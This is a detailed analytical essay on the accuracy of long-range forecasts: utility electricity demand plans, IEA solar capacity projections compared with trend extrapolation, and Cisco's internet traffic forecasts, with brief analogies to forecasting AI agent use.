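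EIA says its projections describe what could happen under stated assumptions, not what will happen. That is a fair defense of the model, but it doesn't justify using the main projection as a forecast without adjusting for laws that may change.

The direction of forecast errors may change again. US electricity use grew by an average of 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2020, according to RTO Insider's *EIA Predicts Strongest Power Demand Growth in Quarter Century*. In June 2026, EIA forecast that use would grow from 4,195 billion kWh in 2025 to 4,397 billion in 2027 (Reuters, 2026), or about 2.4% a year. If that growth occurs, extrapolating the 2005–2020 trend would miss nearly all of it.

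### Twelve western utilities

Carvallo and colleagues carried out the most useful retrospective test of long-range utility forecasts. Many US states require utilities to publish plans for meeting demand over the next 10 to 20 years. The researchers compared the forecasts in plans that 12 western utilities filed between 2003 and 2007 with actual use through 2014. These utilities were the largest in the region that had to file such plans, apart from three in California that follow different rules.

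The main score is the sum of each year's error divided by the sum of actual use. The researchers also rated each model's complexity by the number and type of its variables and by its statistical technique. The table combines their scores and ratings with their descriptions of each utility's method.

| Utility | Complexity | Main method | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Summed error |
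|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | Not documented | Not documented | 2.6% | 0.2% | 19% |
| Avista | Medium | Regression | 1.7% | −0.1% | 17% |
| Nevada Power | Medium | Regression | 2.3% | 0.1% | 13% |
| Sierra Pacific | Low | Time series and regression | 1.4% | −0.9% | 12% |
| Idaho Power | Medium | Regression | 1.4% | −0.1% | 10% |
| Public Service Co. of New Mexico | Low | Customers × use per customer | 2.2% | −1.4% | 7% |
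| Public Service Co. of Colorado | High | Statistically adjusted end-use | 1.8% | −0.4% | 6% |
| Los Angeles | High | Regression | 0.6% | 0.0% | 6% |
| PacifiCorp | Medium | End-use and regression | 1.9% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Seattle | Medium | Regression | 1.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Puget Sound Energy | High | Regression | 1.7% | −0.2% | 1% |
| NorthWestern | Low | Regression | 0.6% | 1.2% | −2% |

Eleven of the 12 utilities overestimated growth in energy use. PacifiCorp is a doubtful case because a second table in the study, which uses slightly different years, shows its first forecast as too low. Forecasts of peak demand, the highest load the system has to meet, were also too high in eight of the 11 cases with data.

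The researchers conclude that more complex models had smaller errors, but that the benefit of added complexity may be small. The journal version, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018), calls complexity and accuracy "mildly correlated". The average summed error, ignoring signs, was 4% for high-complexity models, 10% for medium and 7% for low, so accuracy did not improve steadily with complexity. All three models rated "high" were among the six most accurate of the 11 with complexity ratings, but assigning those ratings at random would produce that result about 12% of the time.

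Even that advantage depends on how error is measured. When errors are summed over the years, early underestimates cancel later overestimates. Puget Sound Energy's summed error was only 1%, although it predicted growth of 1.7% a year when use was slowly falling. Measured by the gap between forecast and actual growth, the average error was 1.6 percentage points for high-complexity forecasts, 1.4 for medium and 2.2 for low.

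A complex model can also lack bottom-up detail. Puget Sound Energy's regression was among the most elaborate, but it didn't include appliances. Three utilities used statistically adjusted end-use models, which the researchers found did not perform much better than other methods. Colorado's and PacifiCorp's forecasts, which included appliances, each had a summed error of 6%. NorthWestern did better with a regression for small customers based mainly on weather and customer numbers.

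Twelve utilities are too few to show which forecasting method is best, especially when one event, the 2008 recession, dominates the results. It hit all 12, but not equally hard. A utility in a region with a mild recession would look accurate whatever its method, and one with many factories would look worse. Carvallo and colleagues call the recession a useful "stress test", and it shows how forecasts fail when the economy turns. But because all 12 utilities went through the same recession, their results are not independent.

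Most of the utilities were also too sure of their forecasts. Nine of them published low and high cases for energy use, and actual growth fell inside only two of those ranges, NorthWestern's and PacifiCorp's. Colorado's range was 1.6% to 2.0% a year, but its actual growth was −0.4%.

### Why different methods made the same error

About three-quarters of the utilities took their population and economic forecasts from outside sources. In their later plans, seven of the 12 used the same firm, IHS Global Insight. Overestimating the number of households makes a demand forecast too high, whether the model counts air conditioners or fits a curve to past sales. Nevada Power used a local forecast of about three times as much population growth by 2013 as occurred, so its population figure was roughly 20% too high. That overestimate alone could account for the plan's entire 13% summed error.

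One utility planner told the researchers that an outside firm's forecasts had consistently overstated the speed of the recovery. The planner suspected that utilities kept using the firm because state governments used it too, which made its figures easier to defend to regulators. Forecasts of agent use would also share errors if they all took adoption rates from one survey.

Utilities were also slow to revise their expectations. Avista's successive plans predicted the following growth rates to 2014:

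| First year of forecast | Forecast growth per year to 2014 | Actual growth per year to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.35% | −0.07% |
| 2007 | 2.60% | −0.38% |
| 2009 | 1.78% | −0.41% |
| 2011 | 1.62% | −1.11% |

Each plan started from more recent data, but the last was less accurate than the first. Avista assumed in 2009 that the recession would end by 2011, but didn't report a recovery in local population and jobs until its 2015 plan. Portland General Electric's 2007 plan stated that overall demand "has always rebounded to grow over time". In 2007 the company forecast growth of 1.8% up to 2014, and in 2012 it raised that forecast to 2.3%, while actual growth stayed close to zero.

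That belief is a trend extrapolation. It entered the bottom-up models through their economic inputs, so the models depended more on past trends than their structure suggests.

Industrial customers caused a third problem. Utilities usually ask their largest customers about their plans. Companies commonly announce that they will open or expand a plant but rarely warn that they will close one, so adding up their answers gives a total that is too high, even if every company answers honestly. Utilities that sold a larger share of their power to industry tended to have larger errors. Data centers' requests for grid connections pose the same problem today.

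### Do utilities gain from high forecasts?

Some critics argue that the overestimates serve the utilities' interests. A regulated utility can usually earn a return on the power plants it builds, which customers pay for through their bills, and a high forecast helps justify building them. Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues make this case about utilities in four southeastern states in *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast* (2026). They write that these utilities are guaranteed to recover the cost of new capacity, so the risk of building too much often falls on customers.

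The main historical evidence cited for the claim that utilities exaggerate demand comes from Georgia Power, whose forecasts of peak demand from 2007 to 2016 were consistently too high. Its forecasts from 2017 through the pandemic were closer to actual demand. The 2023 forecast turned sharply upward again, and its outcome is not yet known. If the utility had the same reason to exaggerate throughout, that reason cannot explain why its forecasts became more accurate for several years. The recession and slow recovery could explain the earlier overestimates without any bias.

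Forecasters that don't build power plants made similar mistakes. EIA overestimated energy use through the same period, and Hudson and Jorgenson did so in 1979. The city-owned utilities in Los Angeles and Seattle, which have no shareholders, also forecast too much growth, but by an average of about 0.8 percentage points a year, compared with 1.8 for the ten investor-owned utilities in the western study. The gap is what one would expect if profit made the error worse, but two cities are too few to show that it did.

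The utilities' capacity additions give the critics more support. Between 2007 and 2014, the 12 western utilities acquired more than 8 gigawatts of capacity available at peak demand, while peak demand grew by less than 1 gigawatt. Retirements of old plants explain about a third of the excess. Many of the utilities' plans included low-growth scenarios that called for less capacity or later construction, but Carvallo and colleagues found little sign that utilities followed them when demand stalled.

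Utilities reply that high forecasts can cost them money too. NREL noted in 1994 that utilities had suffered serious financial losses by acting on forecasts that were too high, because unneeded plants are enormously expensive. Forecasts that are too low are also risky, since large plants take years to approve and build, and customers could face shortages in the meantime. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that the western utilities may have kept adding capacity in case demand rebounded faster than they could build. This would explain why they planned spare capacity, but a utility can do that openly without raising its central forecast.

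The record therefore doesn't show that utilities inflated their forecasts on purpose, but a utility has less reason to correct its errors when it can pass on their cost. The strength of this effect depends on the regulator. Utilities with guaranteed cost recovery, which Manickaraj and colleagues describe in the Southeast, have much less reason to avoid high forecasts than utilities that may have to absorb the cost of an idle plant.

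## Solar power: where trend extrapolation did better

Utilities' detailed models mostly overestimated growth in electricity demand, while detailed models of solar power predicted far too little growth. Between about 2010 and 2025, extending solar's past growth would usually have given a more accurate forecast than those solar models did. Solar is therefore the best case in the energy record for trend extrapolation, although the method failed badly in 2026.

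### Costs, limits and curves

An energy-system model calculates how much of each kind of power plant the world will build. The modeler divides the world into regions, estimates each region's demand, and enters the cost of every technology and the policies governments have adopted. The model then finds the cheapest mix of plants that meets demand, and adds up the solar plants in all regions to get its solar forecast.

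In many of these models, solar gets cheaper as the industry builds more of it, and lower costs lead to more building. Without limits, this feedback can make the modeled world switch entirely to solar implausibly fast. Modelers therefore add limits, such as a maximum growth rate and a minimum cost.

A trend forecaster can instead use an experience curve, also called Wright's law, which relates cost to everything the industry has produced so far:

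C = C₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b)

C₀ is the cost when cumulative production is X₀, and C is the cost when it reaches X. The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, and it equals 1 − 2^(−b). *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives a learning rate of 25% for silicon solar modules over 40 years, so 2^(−b) is 0.75 and b is 0.415. If a module costs $100 when the industry has made 500 gigawatts (GW), it will cost 100 × 2^(−0.415) = $75 at 1,000 GW and about $56 at 2,000 GW.

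The formula gives the cost at a given level of cumulative production, so the cost at a given date depends on how fast production grows. With a 25% learning rate, costs fall by 9% a year if cumulative production doubles every three years, but by less than 5% a year if doubling takes six years. The forecaster therefore also needs a growth curve fitted to past installations. The simplest curve assumes a constant percentage growth rate, while others level off as the market fills up.

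### The International Energy Agency's projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected in the 2010 edition of its annual *World Energy Outlook* that solar capacity would be 180 GW in 2024. The world reached that level in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. Actual capacity at the end of 2024 was 2,276 GW, nearly 13 times the projection.

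Later editions forecast over shorter periods, but they were still much too low. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) reports that the world had about 2,974 GW of solar capacity by the end of 2025. The table compares this with the IEA's main scenario, based on governments' existing and announced policies, and with a scenario that assumes much stronger climate policy.

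| Edition | Main scenario for 2025 | Too low by a factor of | Stronger-policy scenario for 2025 | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 715 GW | 4.2 | 814 GW | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 1,319 GW | 2.3 | 1,774 GW | 1.7 |
| 2021 | 1,365 GW | 2.2 | 1,916 GW | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 1,491 GW | 2.0 | 1,938 GW | 1.5 |

These 2025 figures are interpolated between years the IEA published. They also measure the alternating current that plants deliver, which is lower than the panels' rating. Adjusting for this difference would narrow the gaps but not close them.

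Extrapolating a simple trend from the same starting point did better. A forecaster in 2022 knew that capacity had grown 23%, from 773 GW in 2020 to 953 GW in 2021. Four more years at that rate would give about 2,200 GW in 2025, which is too low by a factor of 1.35.

The IEA had considered extrapolation and doubted it. Its article *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, which followed the 2018 Outlook, noted that yearly additions had grown 27% a year for five years, reaching 97 GW in 2017. At that pace they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The agency objected that the policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India added up to only about 70 GW a year. In the main scenario of the 2018 Outlook, yearly additions fell to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

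Continuing the 27% trend gives 97 × 1.27⁸ = 656 GW of additions in 2025. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (IEA PVPS, 2026), from a research program linked to the IEA, puts the actual figure at 698 GW. The IEA's own count is 634 GW, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). The counts differ partly because the larger one includes 90 GW that researchers estimated but could not confirm. The trend, projected eight years ahead, was within about 6% of both counts.

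That success depended on which trend the forecaster chose. Total capacity grew tenfold between 2010 and 2017, or 39% a year. Extrapolating that rate from about 400 GW, instead of extrapolating yearly additions, would have given roughly 5,600 GW in 2025, nearly twice the actual total. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, extrapolated solar to 20% of the world's energy by 2027, but the panels installed by the end of 2025 can supply only about 3% or 4%.

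### Limits that were too tight

Detailed models went wrong mainly because of the limits modelers put in them. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared the minimum costs assumed in many models with actual costs and found that solar had repeatedly become cheaper than the assumed minimum.

Suppose solar costs $1,000 per kilowatt, a rival plant costs the equivalent of $650, and the modeler sets a floor of $700 on solar's cost. At a 25% learning rate, two doublings of production would bring solar down to about $560, below its rival. In the model, the cost stops falling at $700, so solar never becomes cheaper than its rival and the feedback that drove its real growth never starts.

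A cap on growth has a similar effect. If yearly additions can grow by at most 10% a year, they can only double in eight years, whereas at 27% they grow almost sevenfold. Both kinds of limit always lower the solar forecast, so their errors don't cancel when several are combined.

Holding policies fixed was another limitation. In 2008 China's government set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW. Governments raised their targets as panels became cheaper, so adding up existing targets left out part of what was driving growth. In 2025 China alone installed 383 GW, more than five times what the IEA had calculated for all five economies.

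The modelers were also slow to correct their forecasts. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each new Outlook raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected roughly flat yearly additions. The large corrections came late, including one in the agency's 2022 report on renewables, which Carbon Brief covers in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*.

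The Outlooks' solar errors did not come from using detailed models. Writing in pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland found that the Outlooks of 1993 to 2022 were largely accurate on total energy demand, even though they badly underestimated solar. LUT also builds detailed energy-system models, and one of its scenarios, published in 2017, had about 3,500 GW of solar in 2025, only 18% too high. That scenario was designed to reach 100% renewable power, so its accuracy may be partly luck, but it shows that a detailed model with different assumptions could produce fast growth.

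### Tests of cost forecasts

A modeler can take future costs from surveys of experts or from a statistical trend. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both against actual 2019 costs for six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen from water. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. The experts had given ranges of likely costs in structured surveys, and the researchers produced their own ranges with four statistical methods. Some of these methods related cost to cumulative deployment, and the others used Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

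The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the statistical medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But both approaches were too pessimistic, with medians above the actual cost in five of the six cases. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that six related technologies in one period can't show that statistical methods are better in general. The same wave of climate policy may have lowered several of these costs at once.

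Way and colleagues looked at a larger set of forecasts for solar alone. Nine modeling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. A $100 system would cost $77 after a decade at the average projected rate and $20 at the actual rate. Each team ran its own model many times, so the errors in the projections are not independent.

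For their own forecasts they used an experience curve with random shocks:

ln Cₜ − ln Cₜ₋₁ = −b × (ln Xₜ − ln Xₜ₋₁) + uₜ + 0.19uₜ₋₁

The first term on the right is the ordinary experience curve, written as a yearly change. The shock uₜ covers everything else that moves costs, such as a shortage of silicon, and about a fifth of it carries over into the next year. The size of past shocks determines how wide the forecast range should be.

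Researchers had already tested this approach on 50 technologies. They made about 6,000 forecasts from many past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the data available at each date. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. This is much better evidence than one successful forecast, although many of the 6,000 overlap.

When Way and colleagues tested the method on past data for solar and three other energy technologies, they supplied the deployment that actually followed. The results therefore show how well the curve predicts cost once deployment is known. They say they do not try to forecast deployment, so the test doesn't show how well anyone could have predicted how many solar panels would be installed.

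Even statistical forecasts can underestimate how fast solar costs fall. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) forecast costs country by country and found that its solar cost forecasts were too high.

### Were the projections ever meant as forecasts?

Like the US government's EIA, the IEA says its Outlook sets out scenarios, not forecasts, as the German broadcaster DW has reported. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) argues more broadly for using such models to study how an energy system works rather than to predict its future.

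This defense explains only part of the error, because the scenarios with much stronger policies were also too low. In the 2022 edition's path to net-zero emissions, yearly solar additions peaked at 657 GW in 2040, but the world installed 698 GW in 2025 without adopting the policies that the path required.

The agency's medium-term reports, which it does call forecasts, had the same fault. New renewable capacity reached a record 153 GW in 2015, and one forecast had annual additions falling to 134 GW in 2017, according to Carbon Brief. Solar and wind alone added 141 GW that year.

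### Choosing solar after it succeeded

Solar is easy to pick in hindsight as a case where extrapolation worked, because it kept growing. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind have in recent decades, but then it leveled off, so extrapolating its early growth would have produced far too high a forecast.

An experience curve would have given some warning, because nuclear power did not get steadily cheaper as the industry grew. But falling costs don't guarantee growth. Onshore wind kept getting cheaper after 2015, yet yearly additions of wind power fell from 65 GW to 44 GW in two years.

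Solar is also unusual because its costs have fallen steadily. Way and colleagues write that the vast majority of technologies have stayed at about the same inflation-adjusted cost, and that only a select group improves steadily. A fair test of trend extrapolation would choose technologies before anyone knew which group they belonged to.

The broadest studies come close to that but fall short. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law predicted costs best, with Moore's law close behind. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but selected by outcome, dropping 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. Even the full lists favor survivors, since a product that fails early rarely leaves a long record of costs. Both studies test forecasts of cost, so they provide no success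 rate for extrapolating deployment.

Researchers have made some progress in identifying early which technologies will improve quickly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who ask experts how complex a design is and how much each installation must be customized, then convert the answers into a range of learning rates. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. However, this test covered only three technologies, all with known outcomes, and Way and colleagues note that modularity, a similar design trait, explains little of the difference in how fast technologies improve.

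### The trend breaks in 2026

The 27% trend that was nearly right for 2025 gives 834 GW for 2026. The IEA now expects 547 GW, a fall of 14% from 2025 and the first decline in more than a decade. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects 556 GW. The trend is therefore about 50% above both forecasts, one year after its best result. Growth had already slowed to 16% in 2025, but applying that rate to the IEA's 2025 count would still have given about 735 GW.

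Most of the decline is in China, where BloombergNEF expects installations to fall 37%, to 243 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). China stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar power, and developers must now sell at much lower market prices. Several large markets also have so much solar at midday that the power is worth little and grid operators sometimes switch plants off.

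In its article after the 2018 Outlook, the IEA had warned that dependence on policy and the falling value of midday power could stop solar's growth. It was right about these risks, but yearly additions first rose to about seven times their 2017 level.

Detailed forecasts gave little notice of the decline. As late as August 2026, BloombergNEF expected 649 GW for the year. A flat projection would have done better. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the IEA's 2025 Outlook included a scenario with additions averaging about 540 GW a year to 2035. That is almost exactly what the agency now expects for 2026, although similar flat projections had been wrong for most of the previous fifteen years.

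Extrapolation worked for solar while factories could keep expanding, each doubling made panels cheaper, and the market was small compared with the demand that lower prices could create. Modelers then had no good way to measure the limits on growth, and guessing them made forecasts worse than leaving them out. Once solar was large enough to push down the price of its own electricity, the limits became measurable in midday prices and in the hours when plants had to switch off, which a forecast based only on the growth rate ignores.

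## Internet traffic: forecasts from users, devices and minutes of video

Solar forecasters can check their work against counts of installed panels, but nobody measures total internet traffic, because it crosses thousands of private networks. Cisco (2018), a maker of networking equipment, said that governments, regulators and telecom companies relied on its estimates instead. Its Visual Networking Index projected world traffic five years ahead from the number of users, the time they spent online and the data they used per minute. Models of agent use have a similar structure, with tasks in place of minutes and tokens in place of data. Other forecasters built on Cisco's totals, including some who used them to scale estimates of data centers' energy use.

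### How Cisco built its total

Cisco (2018) explains the method using internet video as an example:

1. Count the users, by combining analysts' forecasts of broadband connections with data on public hotspots and population forecasts by age.
2. Estimate how many use each application. Cisco assumes that everyone who watches online video watches short clips, then estimates how many also watch long programs or live broadcasts.
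3. Estimate the minutes each user spends. Online minutes must fit within the time people spend watching any video, including television.
4. Convert minutes into data. Data per minute rises about as fast as average broadband speed, less 7% a year for better compression. Cisco then adjusts it for each country's speeds, screens and devices.
5. Multiply users, minutes and data per minute.
6. Reassign traffic that moves between mobile and fixed networks, such as when a phone connects to home Wi-Fi.

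Suppose a country has 1 million users, 60% of them watch long programs for 1,200 minutes a month, and each minute uses 20 megabytes. The total is 600,000 × 1,200 × 20 = 14.4 billion megabytes, or 14.4 petabytes, a month. If broadband speed grows 14% a year, data per minute grows by about 6% a year after compression. In five years, the same viewing would produce 19.3 petabytes a month.

The fourth step builds a trend into the bottom-up model. Cisco (2009) introduced the link to speed to estimate traffic where it had no detailed forecast of demand. Faster connections let people watch sharper video, but Cisco describes the evidence that use rises with speed as anecdotal, and says the rise in use can lag the rise in speed by a few months to several years.

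Cisco also compared its results with network operators' data and other outside figures. Some of these checks could catch an error of a factor of ten, but were too loose to catch one of 20%. In 2009 Cisco multiplied 17 million players of large online games by 80 hours a month and 20 megabytes an hour to get 27 petabytes a month. Its own estimate for all online gaming was 47 petabytes, and it judged the difference reasonable because its category was broader. For Japan, a government estimate of 307 petabytes a month of broadband traffic fell between Cisco's figures of 268 for consumers and 443 for consumers and businesses together.

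### The forecast for 2017

Cisco (2013) forecast that world traffic would grow from about 44 exabytes (billion gigabytes) a month in 2012 to nearly 121 in 2017. Five years later Cisco estimated the 2017 total at 122, so the forecast was about 1% too low.

The growth rate was much less accurate. Nowell (2019), in *Cisco VNI Forecast update*, includes a Cisco slide that sets the projected growth of 22.6% a year beside "actual" growth of 27.4%. From the same starting point, those rates would produce totals 21% apart after five years:

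1.274⁵ / 1.226⁵ = 3.36 / 2.77 = 1.21

According to the slide's caption, actual growth was within 10% of projected growth. That is true only in percentage points, where the gap is 4.8. In relative terms, 27.4% is about 21% higher than 22.6%.

The forecast for 2017 was nearly right because Cisco had since lowered its estimate for 2012. In the same slides, traffic for 2012 is given as 437 exabytes, or 36.4 exabytes a month.

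| | 2012, exabytes a month | Growth per year | 2017, exabytes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made in 2013 | 43.5 | 22.6% | 120.6 |
| Estimate made in 2018 | 36.4 | 27.4% | 122 |
| 2013 growth rate from the restated base | 36.4 | 22.6% | 101 |

Cisco's starting level was too high and its growth rate was too low, and the two errors almost canceled. If Cisco had started from the later figure and kept the same growth rate, its forecast would have been 17% too low.

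Restating the base also changes how accurate older forecasts appear. In 2008 Cisco forecast 522 exabytes for 2012, which is almost exactly the total it published in 2013 but 19% above the restated total. The match could be luck, or the original estimate may have relied on the same assumptions as the forecast.

Some of the traffic Cisco called "actual" was estimated. Cisco first put mobile traffic in 2016 at 7.2 exabytes a month and later revised it to 6.7. When a user asked about the change on the company's forum, Cisco (2019) replied that the first year of each forecast is an estimate, which it corrects a year later as operators and regulators report their data. Cisco put mobile traffic in 2017 at 11.5 exabytes a month, so the correction raises that year's growth from 60% to 71%. The 2017 figure was also the first year of a forecast, so the "actual" growth on Cisco's slide used an estimate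 for its final year.

Cisco's forecast of mobile traffic for 2017, like its forecast of total traffic, was close because it started from too high a figure and predicted too little growth. Cisco (2013) predicted 11.2 exabytes a month, 3% below the later estimate. The forecast started from 885 petabytes a month in 2012, as APMdigest's *Cisco Projects 13-Fold Growth in Mobile Internet Data Traffic* reported, but Cisco later cut that figure to 686. The same predicted growth from the lower figure would have given 8.7 exabytes a month, 25% below the later estimate.

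Cisco's revised forecast for 2017 was less accurate than its earlier one, even though it was made closer to the date. Cisco (2014) estimated that traffic had reached 51.2 exabytes a month in 2013 and cut its forecast for 2017 to 109.7 exabytes a month, which was 10% too low.

Even so, the model did better than a simple trend. Cisco's 2013 edition estimated that traffic had grown more than fourfold in five years. Another fourfold rise would have brought it to 174 exabytes a month in 2017, 43% above the later estimate. Cisco correctly expected growth to slow, but it slowed less than the company forecast. Cisco's growth rate was too low in this case, although one might expect a company that sells network equipment to forecast too high.

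### Were the parts right?

Several components of the 2013 forecast were close to the figures Cisco gave for 2017 five years later.

| In 2017 | Forecast in 2013 | Estimate in 2018 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 3.6 billion | 3.4 billion | +6% |
| Connected devices | 19 billion | 18 billion | +6% |
| Average fixed broadband speed | 39 megabits a second | 39 megabits a second | 0% |
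| Machine-to-machine connections | 6 billion | 6.1 billion | −2% |
| Machine-to-machine traffic | 3.9 exabytes a month | 3.7 exabytes a month | +5% |

Broadband speed is the most convincing of these results, because Cisco took its speed data from an outside testing service. The machine-to-machine figures, which cover equipment such as smart meters and security cameras, are weaker evidence. Cisco estimated much of the traffic itself and could have made the same error in both editions.

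The forecast of time spent watching video was less accurate. In 2013 Cisco expected people to watch 3 trillion minutes of internet video a month by 2017, but Cisco (2017) did not expect that until 2021. Video traffic, however, was higher than forecast. The 2014 edition had predicted 48.9 exabytes a month of consumer internet video in 2017, and the later estimate was 56. Each minute of video probably used more data than Cisco expected, which made up for the shortfall in viewing time.

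For each application, the table compares Cisco's 2009 forecast of consumer traffic in 2013 with the estimate the company published in 2014.

| Consumer internet traffic in 2013, petabytes a month | Forecast in 2009 | Estimate in 2014 | Forecast ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 17,633 | 17,455 | 1.01 |
| File sharing | 10,127 | 6,085 | 1.66 |
| Web, email and data | 3,965 | 5,505 | 0.72 |
| Online gaming | 239 | 26 | 9.2 |
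| Total, including voice calls in 2009 | 32,156 | 29,071 | 1.11 |

The 2014 column includes about 4% of traffic from phones, which the 2009 column leaves out, so the two match slightly less closely than they appear to. The forecast for video, the largest category, was very close. Cisco correctly expected file sharing's share of traffic to fall, but its forecast for file sharing was still much too high. The gaming forecast was off by a factor of nine, but gaming was too small to affect the total.

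Cisco also seems to have changed what it counted as gaming traffic. Its estimate for 2013 was 26 petabytes, less than the 27 it had calculated in 2009 for large online games alone. In 2018 it put gaming traffic for 2017 at about 1 exabyte a month, more than ten times its 2014 forecast of 88 petabytes. The 2018 edition discusses large game downloads as part of gaming traffic, whereas the 2009 edition had counted them as web data.

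### The forecast for 2022 against outside totals

In 2018 Cisco forecast that traffic would grow from 122 exabytes a month in 2017 to 396 in 2022. That is 26% a year, almost the same as the 27.4% of the previous five years. Extrapolating the past rate would have given 409 exabytes, so the detail about users and applications made little difference to the overall total.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, gives an independent comparison in *Despite the rise of mobile broadband* (2023). The ITU's totals cover traffic to and from internet users, so the table leaves out Cisco's category for private corporate networks and television services.

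| Traffic in 2022, exabytes a year | Cisco forecast | ITU estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed internet | 3,279 | 4,378 | −25% |
| Mobile | 930 | 913 | +2% |
| Both | 4,209 | 5,291 | −20% |

Cisco's mobile forecast for 2022 was very close to ITU's estimate because errors in level and growth again offset each other. Cisco had expected 343 exabytes in 2019, while ITU's estimate for that year was 419. Between 2019 and 2022, mobile traffic grew 2.7-fold in Cisco's forecast and 2.2-fold by ITU's count. For fixed networks, Cisco expected traffic to double, and ITU's estimates grew 2.2-fold.

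The pandemic explains some of the difference, because people who stayed at home used household Wi-Fi instead of mobile networks. Cisco expected mobile networks to carry 22% of internet traffic in 2022, but ITU's totals imply 17%, and Analysys Mason's *Future fixed traffic demands depend less on technological leaps* gives 16% for 2023. A forecaster in 2018 could not have foreseen the pandemic, but an operator that planned its mobile network around the forecast would still have misjudged demand.

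ITU's totals are estimates too, and outside sources disagree about how fast traffic grew. ITU's growth rates for 2022 were 10% for fixed networks and 22% for mobile, or about 12% overall. Sandvine (2023), a company that analyzes network traffic, found growth of 23% in data from more than 177 service providers. Cisco's forecast of 24% for 2022 looks nearly exact if Sandvine is right, but about double the actual rate if ITU is right.

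TeleGeography's *Internet Traffic and Capacity Remain Brisk* covers only traffic that crosses borders. That traffic grew 30% a year from 2018 to 2022, the rate Cisco had forecast for average internet traffic worldwide. Cisco expected traffic in the busiest hour to grow faster, at 37% a year, because people watch video at the same time in the evening. But TeleGeography found that peak traffic also grew by only 30% a year. Operators build their networks for peak traffic, and a forecast that assumed 37% growth instead of 30% would overestimate it by 23% after four years.

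Cisco also overestimated video's share of traffic. Its forecast implies that video would make up about 80% of internet traffic in 2022, excluding television services on private networks. Sandvine measured 65%, according to TV Technology's *Video Streaming Traffic Grew by 24% in 2022*. Applying that share to ITU's total gives about 3,400 exabytes of video, almost exactly the volume Cisco forecast. If that figure is right, Cisco forecast video accurately and underestimated everything else. The calculation is only suggestive, though, because Sandvine and ITU may classify traffic differently.

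In that forecast, live video was expected to grow 15-fold in five years and reach about 48 exabytes a month, or 17% of internet video. If Cisco had expected live video to grow only as fast as other internet video, it would have forecast 14 exabytes a month of live video and about 9% less total traffic. Some live viewing replaces recorded video, though, so the effect on the total would be smaller.

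Virtual and augmented reality received far more attention than their traffic justified. Cisco predicted that this traffic would grow 12-fold, from 0.33 exabytes a month to 4.02 in 2022, mainly because of large downloads. The forecast had little history behind it, as virtual reality had generated only 0.018 exabytes a month in 2015, according to Cisco's *Visual Networking Index* (2016). But 4.02 exabytes was 1% of the total forecast for 2022, so the total would hardly have changed even if nobody had used a headset. An accurate total is therefore no evidence that a model can predict whether people will adopt a new technology.

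### "Doubling every 100 days"

In the late 1990s many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Andrew links a 100-day version of the claim to the network company UUNet and its owner, WorldCom.

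Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, found that traffic was actually growing about 100% a year. Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*, estimated the traffic on US internet backbones, the main long-distance links, each December:

| Year | Terabytes a month |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 |

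The claim had once been roughly true. Traffic grew 92-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, doubling about every 112 days. But people kept repeating the claim after growth had slowed. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by 12.5 in a year. At that rate, traffic would have grown from 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 to about 37 million at the end of 2000, over a thousand times Odlyzko's estimate.

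Trend extrapolation could have worked well with better data. A forecaster who had measured the previous year's doubling at the end of 1998 and assumed it would continue would have predicted 40,000 to 64,000 terabytes for 2001, close to Odlyzko's range. But the US government had stopped running the main public backbone in 1995, and private operators did not release their figures. CAIDA, a group that studies internet measurements, notes that real growth data took five years to emerge. Public figures on AI token growth also come mostly from the companies selling the service.

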